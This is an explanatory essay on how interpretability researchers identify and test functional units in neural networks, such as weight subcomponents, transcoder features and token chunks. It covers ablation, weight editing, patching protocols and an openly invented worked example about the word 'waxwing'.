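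Those transcoders were trained on the original model's activations and did well only on them. When each one received activations that already contained the errors of earlier transcoders, the loss rose by about 2.9 to 3.5. Transcoders trained on activations with these errors also did much worse on the original ones. The decomposition's results hardly changed between conditions. This suggests that the transcoders had partly learned to compensate for one another, and it is better evidence for the weight-based approach than the comparison of loss alone.

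### Splitting, and agreement between runs

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* tested for splitting by varying the number of available subcomponents from half to four times the original. The number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, while the number of transcoder features in use grew almost in proportion to the dictionary size. An earlier experiment with the stochastic method had shown something like splitting, but a forum post of the same title attributes that result to a mathematical bug that allowed negative importances.

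A second test matched units between small and large versions by the directions they write, counting a cosine similarity above 0.5 as a match. Of the small transcoder's features, 57 per cent had more than one match in the large transcoder, compared with 2.7 per cent of subcomponents. This may be partly because subcomponents have few matches of any kind, since two runs of the decomposition don't agree very well. The next table gives the average similarity between each unit's direction and its closest counterpart in a run with a different random seed.

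| What the researchers compared | Similarity |
|---|---|
| Subcomponents, directions read | 0.52 |
| Subcomponents, directions written | 0.48 |
| Transcoders trained on the final output | 0.44 |
| Transcoders trained on their own layer | 0.81 |
| Untrained subcomponents, either direction | 0.13 |

For whole subcomponents, with both directions combined, the similarity was only 0.28. The method can therefore find a stable number of subcomponents without finding the same ones each time.

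Some of the disagreement may come from restricting subcomponents to rank one. If a mechanism needs a matrix of rank two, the method has to represent it as a sum of at least two subcomponents, and many such sums are equally good. Bushnaq and colleagues group subcomponents that tend to be important at the same positions into larger components, but these groups also agreed poorly across runs, with a similarity of 0.32. The procedure can't identify a mechanism whose parts act at different token positions, as the parts of an attention mechanism often do.

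Attention also provides one of the better arguments for looking beyond a network's built-in parts. Several attention heads in the model's second layer attend to recent tokens. Ablating a single subcomponent greatly reduced this behaviour in every head that had shown it strongly, while ablating any other subcomponent of the same kind had no distinguishable effect. A researcher who studied one head at a time would have divided the behaviour into several parts.

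### Six subcomponents or 150

After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues looked for the smallest set of subcomponents that preserves this prediction. Six were enough when they removed everything else. Four carry the information that the princess is female to the position of "lost", and the other two respond to the verb and promote a pronoun. With these six alone, the probability of "her" rises to 0.895.

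The six subcomponents don't fully explain the prediction, because the probability of "her" falls below 0.0005 when a search chooses which other subcomponents to keep. They promote "her" but can't suppress everything that promotes other words. When the researchers required the set to withstand such a search, it grew to 150 subcomponents, and the search could still lower the probability to 0.443. The small circuits that other methods find, including the 11 neurons for "eat" in the Sparse Transformer, may also fail under such a search, because researchers usually test a circuit by removing everything outside it in one particular way.

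The model may not use all 150 for this prediction in normal operation, since some may be in the set only because they counteract artificial combinations that the search creates. The evidence that one of the six plays a role is stronger, because ablating it in the full model changed the top prediction to "his". The model also seems to reuse subcomponents across prompts. The set found for "The prince lost" has 160 subcomponents, including 95 of the 150 for the princess prompt, at the same positions.

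### Editing the weights by hand

If a subcomponent really connects one direction to another, changing the direction it writes should have a predictable effect. In the example with blue and square, replacing A's output of (3, 1) with (0, 5) gives a matrix with rows (0, 1) and (5, 1). A blue circle now produces (0, 5), but a red square still produces (1, 1).

Bushnaq and colleagues used an edit of this kind to change how the model predicts emoticons such as ":)". They chose a subcomponent that is active on the first character of an emoticon but not on the same character elsewhere, and made it write the direction for the letter "o". The model then tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces, like ":o".

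Ordinary training with LoRA, a standard technique that trains a small addition to the weights, could do this better. With 947 examples, LoRA had fewer side effects than the manual edit, both near emoticons and in other text. With only 10 examples, it had fewer side effects near emoticons but more elsewhere. The researchers chose emoticons because the model seemed to have a few subcomponents devoted to them. Since they replaced the subcomponent's output direction, the edit mainly tests whether the subcomponent responds to the right inputs.

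Vigouroux and Sharkey carried out a more demanding test on a 12-layer model with 85 million non-embedding parameters. The model had memorised the endings of two common Python lines, "import numpy as np" and "import pandas as pd". They decomposed only the weights involved in these two lines and left everything else in one large remainder. They then took two pairs of subcomponents, each with one specific to numpy and one specific to pandas, and swapped the write directions within each pair.

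After the swap, the model completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np", including in ordinary code. Most other predictions barely changed, even where "np" or "pd" came up in unrelated contexts. The decomposition had been trained to withstand removals, not swaps, so this is fairly independent evidence that these subcomponents connect the inputs and outputs they seem to. But the experiment covered only these two pairs, and a short memorised phrase is an easy case.

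### What limits the method

Success in ablation tests is less independent evidence, because the method selects subcomponents for passing those tests. Low error on new text shows that the result generalises, and a longer search is a harder test than the one used in training, but both measure the property that training optimised. These tests show that the network can do without the other subcomponents, but they give little evidence of whether a group of important ones works together.

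Training can also miss redundant mechanisms. If either of two mechanisms is enough to produce the right output, minimality encourages the method to treat one as unimportant. Vigouroux and Sharkey built a toy network that learned the same copying task in two separate layers, and their decomposition missed many of the subcomponents involved. They found preliminary signs of the same problem when they decomposed the weights that the four-layer model uses for CSS, a language for styling web pages.

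The choice of text also affects the size of the units. Decomposing the four-layer model for only the numpy and pandas phrases gave 77 subcomponents, but the same phrases use 1,708 in the decomposition trained on general text. Vigouroux and Sharkey explain that subcomponents can merge if they are always active together in the chosen text. The small decomposition is useful for editing those phrases, but its subcomponents may combine several that the model uses separately on other text.

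The method also takes a lot of computation. Going by its published dimensions, the network that estimates importance has about 540 million parameters, roughly 19 times as many as the weights it helps to explain. It also takes the whole passage as input, including later tokens that the model has not yet processed. Decomposing only part of a model takes less computation, and the CSS decomposition used about 7 per cent as much as the full one. The forum post describes the approach as more or less ready for models people care about. Vigouroux and Sharkey are more cautious, and say that the largest language models would require several orders of magnitude more scale, with no known mechanisms to check the results against.

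A reader of the post worried that the method depends on each component mattering for only a few tokens, while the circuits most relevant to safety, such as those for deception, might be active on many. The penalty for frequent use does favour components that matter for few tokens, but it doesn't rule out common mechanisms, since the subcomponent that directs attention to recent tokens is important at 96.7 per cent of positions.

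Bushnaq and colleagues doubt whether there is one correct decomposition. They call components that meet all their requirements strong candidates for a network's true mechanisms, but only if one accepts that such mechanisms exist outside toy networks. Neural networks may be easy to train partly because many different settings of the weights work equally well. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that there may likewise be many equally good decompositions, all faithful to the network. If so, two runs could produce different decompositions without either being wrong.

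## How to design a test for functional units

A test can check whether the network uses a candidate unit's parts together, and whether that joint use extends to parts outside the candidate. It can't check the candidate against a single correct list of units if two different decompositions can both be faithful to the network. The table compares how researchers have tested six kinds of unit.

| Candidate unit | What defined it | Independent evidence | Control | What failed |
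|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chase and Simon's chess chunks | Pauses under 2 seconds | Chess relations between pieces | Chance pairs, random boards | Better players recalled more chunks, which the theory had not predicted |
| Feucht and colleagues' word segments | Tokens that become hard for a probe to read | Lists of words and names | Other token positions | Missed over 98% of multi-token words in Llama-2-7b |
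| Wu and colleagues' activation chunks | Average activity on a labelled word | Inserting the pattern changes the text | Autoencoder features, for detection only | Detected prepositions less well |
| Sparse autoencoder features | Sparse reconstruction of activations | Steering and ablation | Random directions, random networks | Features split, merged and changed with the seed |
| Korznikov and colleagues' sparse neurons | The network's design | Small circuits preserve predictions | Dense models of equal loss or width | Removing some circuits did little harm |
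| Bushnaq and colleagues' subcomponents | Weights that tolerate removal of the rest | Editing the weights by hand | Transcoders | Longer searches broke the output, and seeds agreed poorly |

Evidence is most convincing when it could have contradicted the definition of the unit. For example, the relations between chess pieces could have contradicted the 2-second rule. Ablating subcomponents is a weaker test, because training already selected for subcomponents that pass it. Word lists don't depend on a probe's accuracy, but they include only what people count as words.

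A random-network control shows how much of a result depends on training, while a control using a random pattern of the same size shows how much depends on the particular unit. Researchers have rarely tested cohesion, separation and reuse on the same candidate unit.

### Network counterparts of pauses, errors and boundaries

Chess players paused longer between chunks than within them. A standard transformer passes every token through the same layers, so it can't pause at a boundary. Researchers therefore need another sign that a new unit has begun.

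One substitute is the model's uncertainty about the next token. Researchers can measure this as surprisal:

surprisal = −log₂(probability the model gave to the token that came next)

A token with a probability of 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1/64 has 6 bits. Surprisal tends to rise at the start of a word, because a new word is harder to predict than the rest of one already begun. These peaks mostly reflect the text, and a program that only counts which tokens follow which would produce many of them without forming any units. Researchers could look for peaks that the counting program lacks, but even those would reflect the model's predictions about the next token, unlike a chess player's pause, which came while he was retrieving something he had already seen.

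The layer at which a prediction settles matches latency more closely. Researchers can apply the model's final output step to the activation at every layer to get a provisional prediction from each. The settling layer is the first layer after which the top prediction no longer changes. In a model with 32 layers, for example, predictions might settle around layer 12 within a proposed unit and around layer 24 just after it ends.

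Easy predictions probably settle early wherever they occur, so a fair comparison needs positions where the model's final predictions are equally confident. The final output step was trained only on the last layer, so it may decode earlier layers incorrectly. A late settling layer could therefore mean the answer was present earlier in a different form. When confidence is matched, the settling layer is the better of the two substitutes, but both are more useful for proposing boundaries than for confirming them.

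If a network stores several parts as one item, damage should tend to destroy all of them or none. Suppose researchers add enough noise to a layer that each of two parts becomes unrecoverable in 40 per cent of trials. If the losses are independent, both parts will be unrecoverable in 16 per cent of trials. If both are unrecoverable in 35 per cent, the correlation between the losses is (0.35 − 0.16)/(0.4 × 0.6), or about 0.79.

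Some noise levels will damage everything, which would also make parts fail together. The right comparison is with two parts that are equally far apart but on opposite sides of the proposed boundary, under the same noise. Parts can also fail together because the model produces tokens in order, so an error in the first token of a word will probably cause errors in the rest. Researchers can supply the correct earlier tokens before scoring each later one, though the model may then guess the rest of the word from them. Asking the model about the word's meaning avoids much of this problem.

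For boundaries, the natural measure is whether disturbances on the two sides combine. If A and B are two parts of the network's activity, then

extra effect = effect of A and B together − effect of A alone − effect of B alone

The extra effect is zero when A and B contribute separately. It should be large in magnitude when both are inside the same unit, and close to zero when one is inside the unit and the other is outside.

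Whether contributions add up depends on the scale used to measure them. Suppose two independent contributions each add 2 to the log-odds of an answer, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the probability that it is right to the probability that it is wrong. If the probability starts at 50 per cent, the first contribution raises it to 88 per cent and the second to 98 per cent. The contributions add up exactly in log-odds, but in percentage points the second seems much weaker than the first. Researchers should therefore choose the scale in advance and check that contributions known to be separate add up on it.

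The same measure works for units that have no position in a text, such as a group of neurons. The edge of the group lies between members and non-members, so the test needs a rule for choosing neighbours, such as taking the non-members that are most often active at the same time as the members.

### Where the comparison with chess breaks down

Recall tests reveal the chunks chess players use because a player can hold only a few items in mind. A language model has no such limit when it copies a passage in its context, because it keeps activations for every token and can attend to any of them. It could copy the passage perfectly one token at a time, so if its recall showed no chunks, that would be poor evidence that the model has no units.

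Networks have limits too. For instance, superposition works only if few concepts are present at once. But we have no reason to assume that an overloaded network will fail at the boundaries between its units, as a player's memory seems to.

Researchers studying chess masters had to rely mostly on behaviour because they could not delete one piece from a chunk in a master's memory. In a network, researchers can remove one part, restore it, remove another and run the same input again with everything else unchanged. They can therefore use behaviour to choose where to look and interventions to decide whether a unit is functional, as long as they check that a patch has not activated a dormant pathway.

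### A protocol, and what each failure would mean

Hu and colleagues provide a framework for such tests, based partly on the history of neuroscience. Their starting point is that every result depends on how researchers measured it. They add five principles:

- Treat the choice of unit as a hypothesis.
- Distinguish information that is present from information that the network uses.
- Distinguish having some effect from having a particular role.
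- Work out how the roles depend on one another.
- Look for what stays the same across conditions, and revise the unit if necessary.

Hu and colleagues intend researchers to move back and forth between these principles, not work through them once as a checklist. A practical protocol still needs an order, and it makes sense to start with the tests that take the least work.

Before any test, researchers should write down which parts belong to the unit, what it does, and on which inputs. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, audited ten papers and found that none had a section on the assumptions behind its causal claims. The papers often used good ablation or faithfulness scores to support causal claims without stating the assumptions this required. Lin and Liu picked the papers deliberately, so the audit doesn't measure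 how common the problem is, though a larger audit by two human coders had similar results. Lin and Liu want authors to list their assumptions, stress-test at least one, and explain what would change if it failed.

It also helps to try the whole test on a network with known parts. In the Sparse Transformer, a good test should usually accept single neurons and reject arbitrary mixtures of unrelated ones.

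1. Extract the unit from one dataset and test it on another. The second dataset should differ in whatever the claim treats as irrelevant. Lamsiyah and colleagues note that a feature for a grammatical contrast should survive a change of vocabulary, but a feature for a particular word need not. The data must also separate the possible explanations. As Joshi and colleagues explain, if sentiment and topic always change together, a method can't recover them as separate variables. A candidate that fails on new data may only describe the original sample, or its name may be too broad.

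2. Use evidence that did not define the unit. Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study* of sparse autoencoder features describes a common mistake, in which researchers name a feature after its strongest examples and then cite the same examples to confirm the name. Better evidence could come from the weights, from another extraction method or from the model's behaviour. If the candidate does well only on the measure that produced it, the extraction has succeeded at its own objective, but there is no support yet for a claim about the network.

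3. Compare the candidate with random, shifted and equal-sized units. Equal size matters because removing more of a network usually does more damage. Shifting a unit by one token or swapping one neuron keeps most of its contents and tests its edges. Lamsiyah and colleagues also recommend controls for the edit itself, including edits that should change nothing, edits of the same size elsewhere, and replacement values that occur naturally. If random units do equally well, the result is no evidence for this one. If only the shifted units do, the researchers have probably found something real but put its edges in the wrong place.

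4. Vary the extraction settings, such as the dictionary size, threshold or layer. A setting can distort units as the size of a player's hand may have split chess chunks on a physical board. Barez and colleagues recommend checking that key claims also survive paraphrased inputs, and reporting the fragile findings along with the robust ones. A unit that appears at only one setting is probably an artefact. If it divides into the same parts at several other settings, it may be one level of a hierarchy, and both the whole and the parts deserve testing.

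5. Predict effects and non-effects before intervening. Hu and colleagues suggest specifying where and when an effect should appear, which quantities should change and which should not. Mechanistic Validity arranges the tests in a grid of nine cells. A researcher ablates the feature, amplifies it or ablates a neighbouring feature, and measures each effect on the feature's own task, a related task and an unrelated one. For a deception feature, the related task might involve sarcasm or fiction. According to the case study, even the best-characterised features have data in only two cells. If the expected effect is missing, the network may not use the unit, or something else may be compensating. Unexpected effects on other tasks suggest that the unit does more than its name implies.

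6. Remove parts in combination. Researchers should remove each part alone, then several together, then the unit along with any suspected backups. Bushnaq and colleagues describe two components that push the output in opposite directions, so that removing both changes nothing but removing either one does. If every part contributes the same amount whether or not the others are present, the candidate is a collection of separate parts. A unit with 20 parts has over a million possible combinations, so researchers have to choose. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest concentrating on the removals that someone would realistically carry out when studying or editing the model.

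7. Repeat the test across seeds and inputs. If two extractions from the same network disagree, the difference comes from the method, because the network has not changed. If two separately trained networks disagree, they may really work differently. Hu and colleagues cite studies in which the algorithm that a circuit carries out stayed fairly consistent over training and across model sizes, although the components that carried it out changed. A failure at this step is therefore a reason to look for something larger that recurs, and to begin again with that as the candidate.

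For the ablations in steps 5 and 6, Barez and colleagues score necessity as the share of normal performance that the model loses without the unit. This score understates necessity when a model can succeed by guessing. If accuracy on questions with four options falls from 80 per cent to 25, the model is doing no better than guessing, yet the score is only 0.69. Subtracting the 25 per cent expected from guessing from both accuracies first gives a necessity of 1.

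Hu and colleagues describe a mouse experiment that shows why combinations matter. While a mouse waits to make a movement, neurons in both hemispheres of a motor area show activity that predicts the movement. When researchers briefly silenced one side, the activity soon recovered, but when they silenced both, it had not recovered by the end of the delay. Either hemisphere could maintain the plan and help restore it in the other, which the researchers would have missed if they had silenced only one side.

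### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A tokenizer splits "waxwing", the name of a bird, into "w", "ax" and "wing". A drop in the information probes can recover suggests that a model treats the three tokens as a unit, and researchers want to test this with patching.

Suppose "waxwing" and "armadillo" each have three tokens. The researchers record the model's activity on "The brown waxwing flew away" and patch some of it into the model's run on "The red armadillo slept there". They patch at an early layer, before the model has combined the pieces of a word. The model then answers one question each about the animal's colour, what kind of animal it was and what it did. For each question, the researchers measure in log-odds how far the patch moves the model from the second sentence's answer towards the first's, and they add up the three movements.

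The table shows the results of dividing a stretch of the first sentence at different points and patching the two sides separately or together.

| Where the cut falls | Left side alone | Right side alone | Together | Extra effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "brown" / "waxwing" | 3.0 | 6.0 | 9.2 | 0.2 |
| "w" / "ax" + "wing" | 0.4 | 2.1 | 6.0 | 3.5 |
| "w" + "ax" / "wing" | 0.8 | 1.3 | 6.0 | 3.9 |
| "waxwing" / "flew" | 6.0 | 2.8 | 9.1 | 0.3 |

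Patching "brown" changes the colour whether or not the researchers also patch the bird, so the effects on the two sides of the boundary between them are nearly additive. Patching the pieces of "waxwing" has little effect when done separately but a large effect when done together. The fact that the pieces all bear on the same question isn't enough to explain this, because three pieces that each independently suggested a bird would have additive effects.

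The researchers score a segment as the smallest extra effect inside it minus the largest one at its edges. "Waxwing" scores 3.5 − 0.3 = 3.2. They then shift the boundaries by one token. The segment "brown" + "w" + "ax" has an extra effect of 0.1 inside and 4.0 at the edge where it cuts off "wing", so it scores −3.9. The segment "ax" + "wing" + "flew" scores −3.6.

Before starting, they set two conditions for accepting the unit. It had to score above 2 and beat both shifted versions in at least 80 of 100 new sentences, and no more than 10 of 100 ordinary three-word sequences could do the same. The unit passes in 87 sentences, and 4 of the ordinary sequences pass. They also predicted that patching "waxwing" would barely change the colour answer, and it moves by only 0.1. They therefore accept the claim that the model uses these three tokens together to work out what kind of animal the sentence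 describes.

The decision doesn't cover everything the model does with the word. If a separate test of copying the word exactly found extra effects of only about 0.3 inside it, the model would be using three separate tokens for copying. The unit's edges might also move in another context. "Cedar waxwing" is the name of a species, and if the extra effect between "cedar" and "waxwing" is 2.5, the score for "waxwing" falls to 1.0. "Waxwing" then fails the test, probably because the unit is the whole name.

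### One right set of units, or several

In the example, the same three tokens are one unit for meaning and three for copying. Someone who believes a network has one right set of units can reply that the model contains two mechanisms, each with its own units, and that a complete list would include both. Someone who believes in several right sets will deny that a complete list exists and say that the researchers' question determined the units.

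A good argument for a single set of functional units is that a trained network is a fixed program, so whether removing one part changes what another contributes doesn't depend on what the researcher wanted to know. Methods can also disagree because one is wrong, as when autoencoders missed features that researchers had planted.

Proposals that borrow standards from other sciences mostly favour this side. Mechanistic Validity judges sparse autoencoder features by criteria from philosophy of science, neuroscience, pharmacology, measurement theory and interpretability itself. It takes from measurement theory the rule that an instrument can't be valid if it gives a different result each time, which counts against dictionaries that change with the random seed. It takes from pharmacology the practice of testing several doses and recording side effects. It gives the typical feature its lowest grade,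 "Proposed", and rates the strongest close to "Causally suggestive".

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) rates four families of interpretability methods on whether their claims are falsifiable, reproducible and able to predict behaviour. Sparse autoencoders fail on reproducibility and get a "maybe" on the other two. Probing passes on reproducibility, but no family meets all three standards.

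These standards are useful, although the case study overstates some of the gaps. For example, Mueller and colleagues measured the side effects of steering, and Guo and colleagues compared different strengths. The rule about repeated measurement is also less conclusive than it sounds. Unlike two different readings of a person's weight, two different divisions of a country, such as counties and river basins, can both be correct. But two runs that differ only in their random seed are attempts to answer the same question, so if their results disagree, either the method has failed or the question has several equally good answers.

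Bushnaq and colleagues take the second possibility seriously, and their own grouping procedure shows how a choice of scale can enter. It merges subcomponents into larger components when this shortens the overall description of what the network uses. A number α sets how much the procedure counts the size of the parts that a person has to inspect. For two subcomponents that matter equally often, merging shortens the description roughly when

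α < [c / (1 − c)] × log₂(k) / 2

Here k is the number of components and c is how often one subcomponent matters when the other does. With k = 1,024, a pair with c = 0.9 merges if α is below 45, and a pair with c = 0.5 merges if α is below 5. At α = 10, the first pair counts as one unit and the second as two. At α = 50, neither pair merges. The network is the same in each case. Bushnaq and colleagues say that they did not tune α carefully. They also suggest that a future method could describe a network at several resolutions, from a few important subcomponents to a longer and more accurate list.

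Leask and colleagues are unsure whether any canonical set of units exists. Joshi and colleagues focus on what researchers can distinguish with the evidence. In their example, an experimenter without a magnet can't tell apart two iron filings that look and weigh the same, though only one is magnetised. Two accounts of a network may likewise agree on every test so far and differ on the next one. This is a limit on what researchers know and doesn't imply that both accounts are right.

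Hu and colleagues allow for several levels of description. Neuroscientists first explained perception through single selective cells, then through patterns across many cells, and later through how those patterns change over time. Each kind of description helped answer different questions. In their last principle, though, Hu and colleagues still favour whatever stays the same across conditions.

The dispute has limited bearing on any particular test. Two sets of units can both be right if they lead to the same predictions for every intervention. For instance, one set might include "waxwing", and the other its three pieces along with the way they combine. If two sets lead to different predictions for the same intervention, an experiment can rule out at least one of them, so researchers can accept several sets and still reject some of what an extraction method returns.

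Some networks, or parts of networks, may also have no sharp units. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that a network can be divided into separate functional parts only if it uses different parts on different inputs. If a network's dependence on its parts faded gradually from one part to the next, an extraction method would still return a list of units, but moving their boundaries would barely change the scores.
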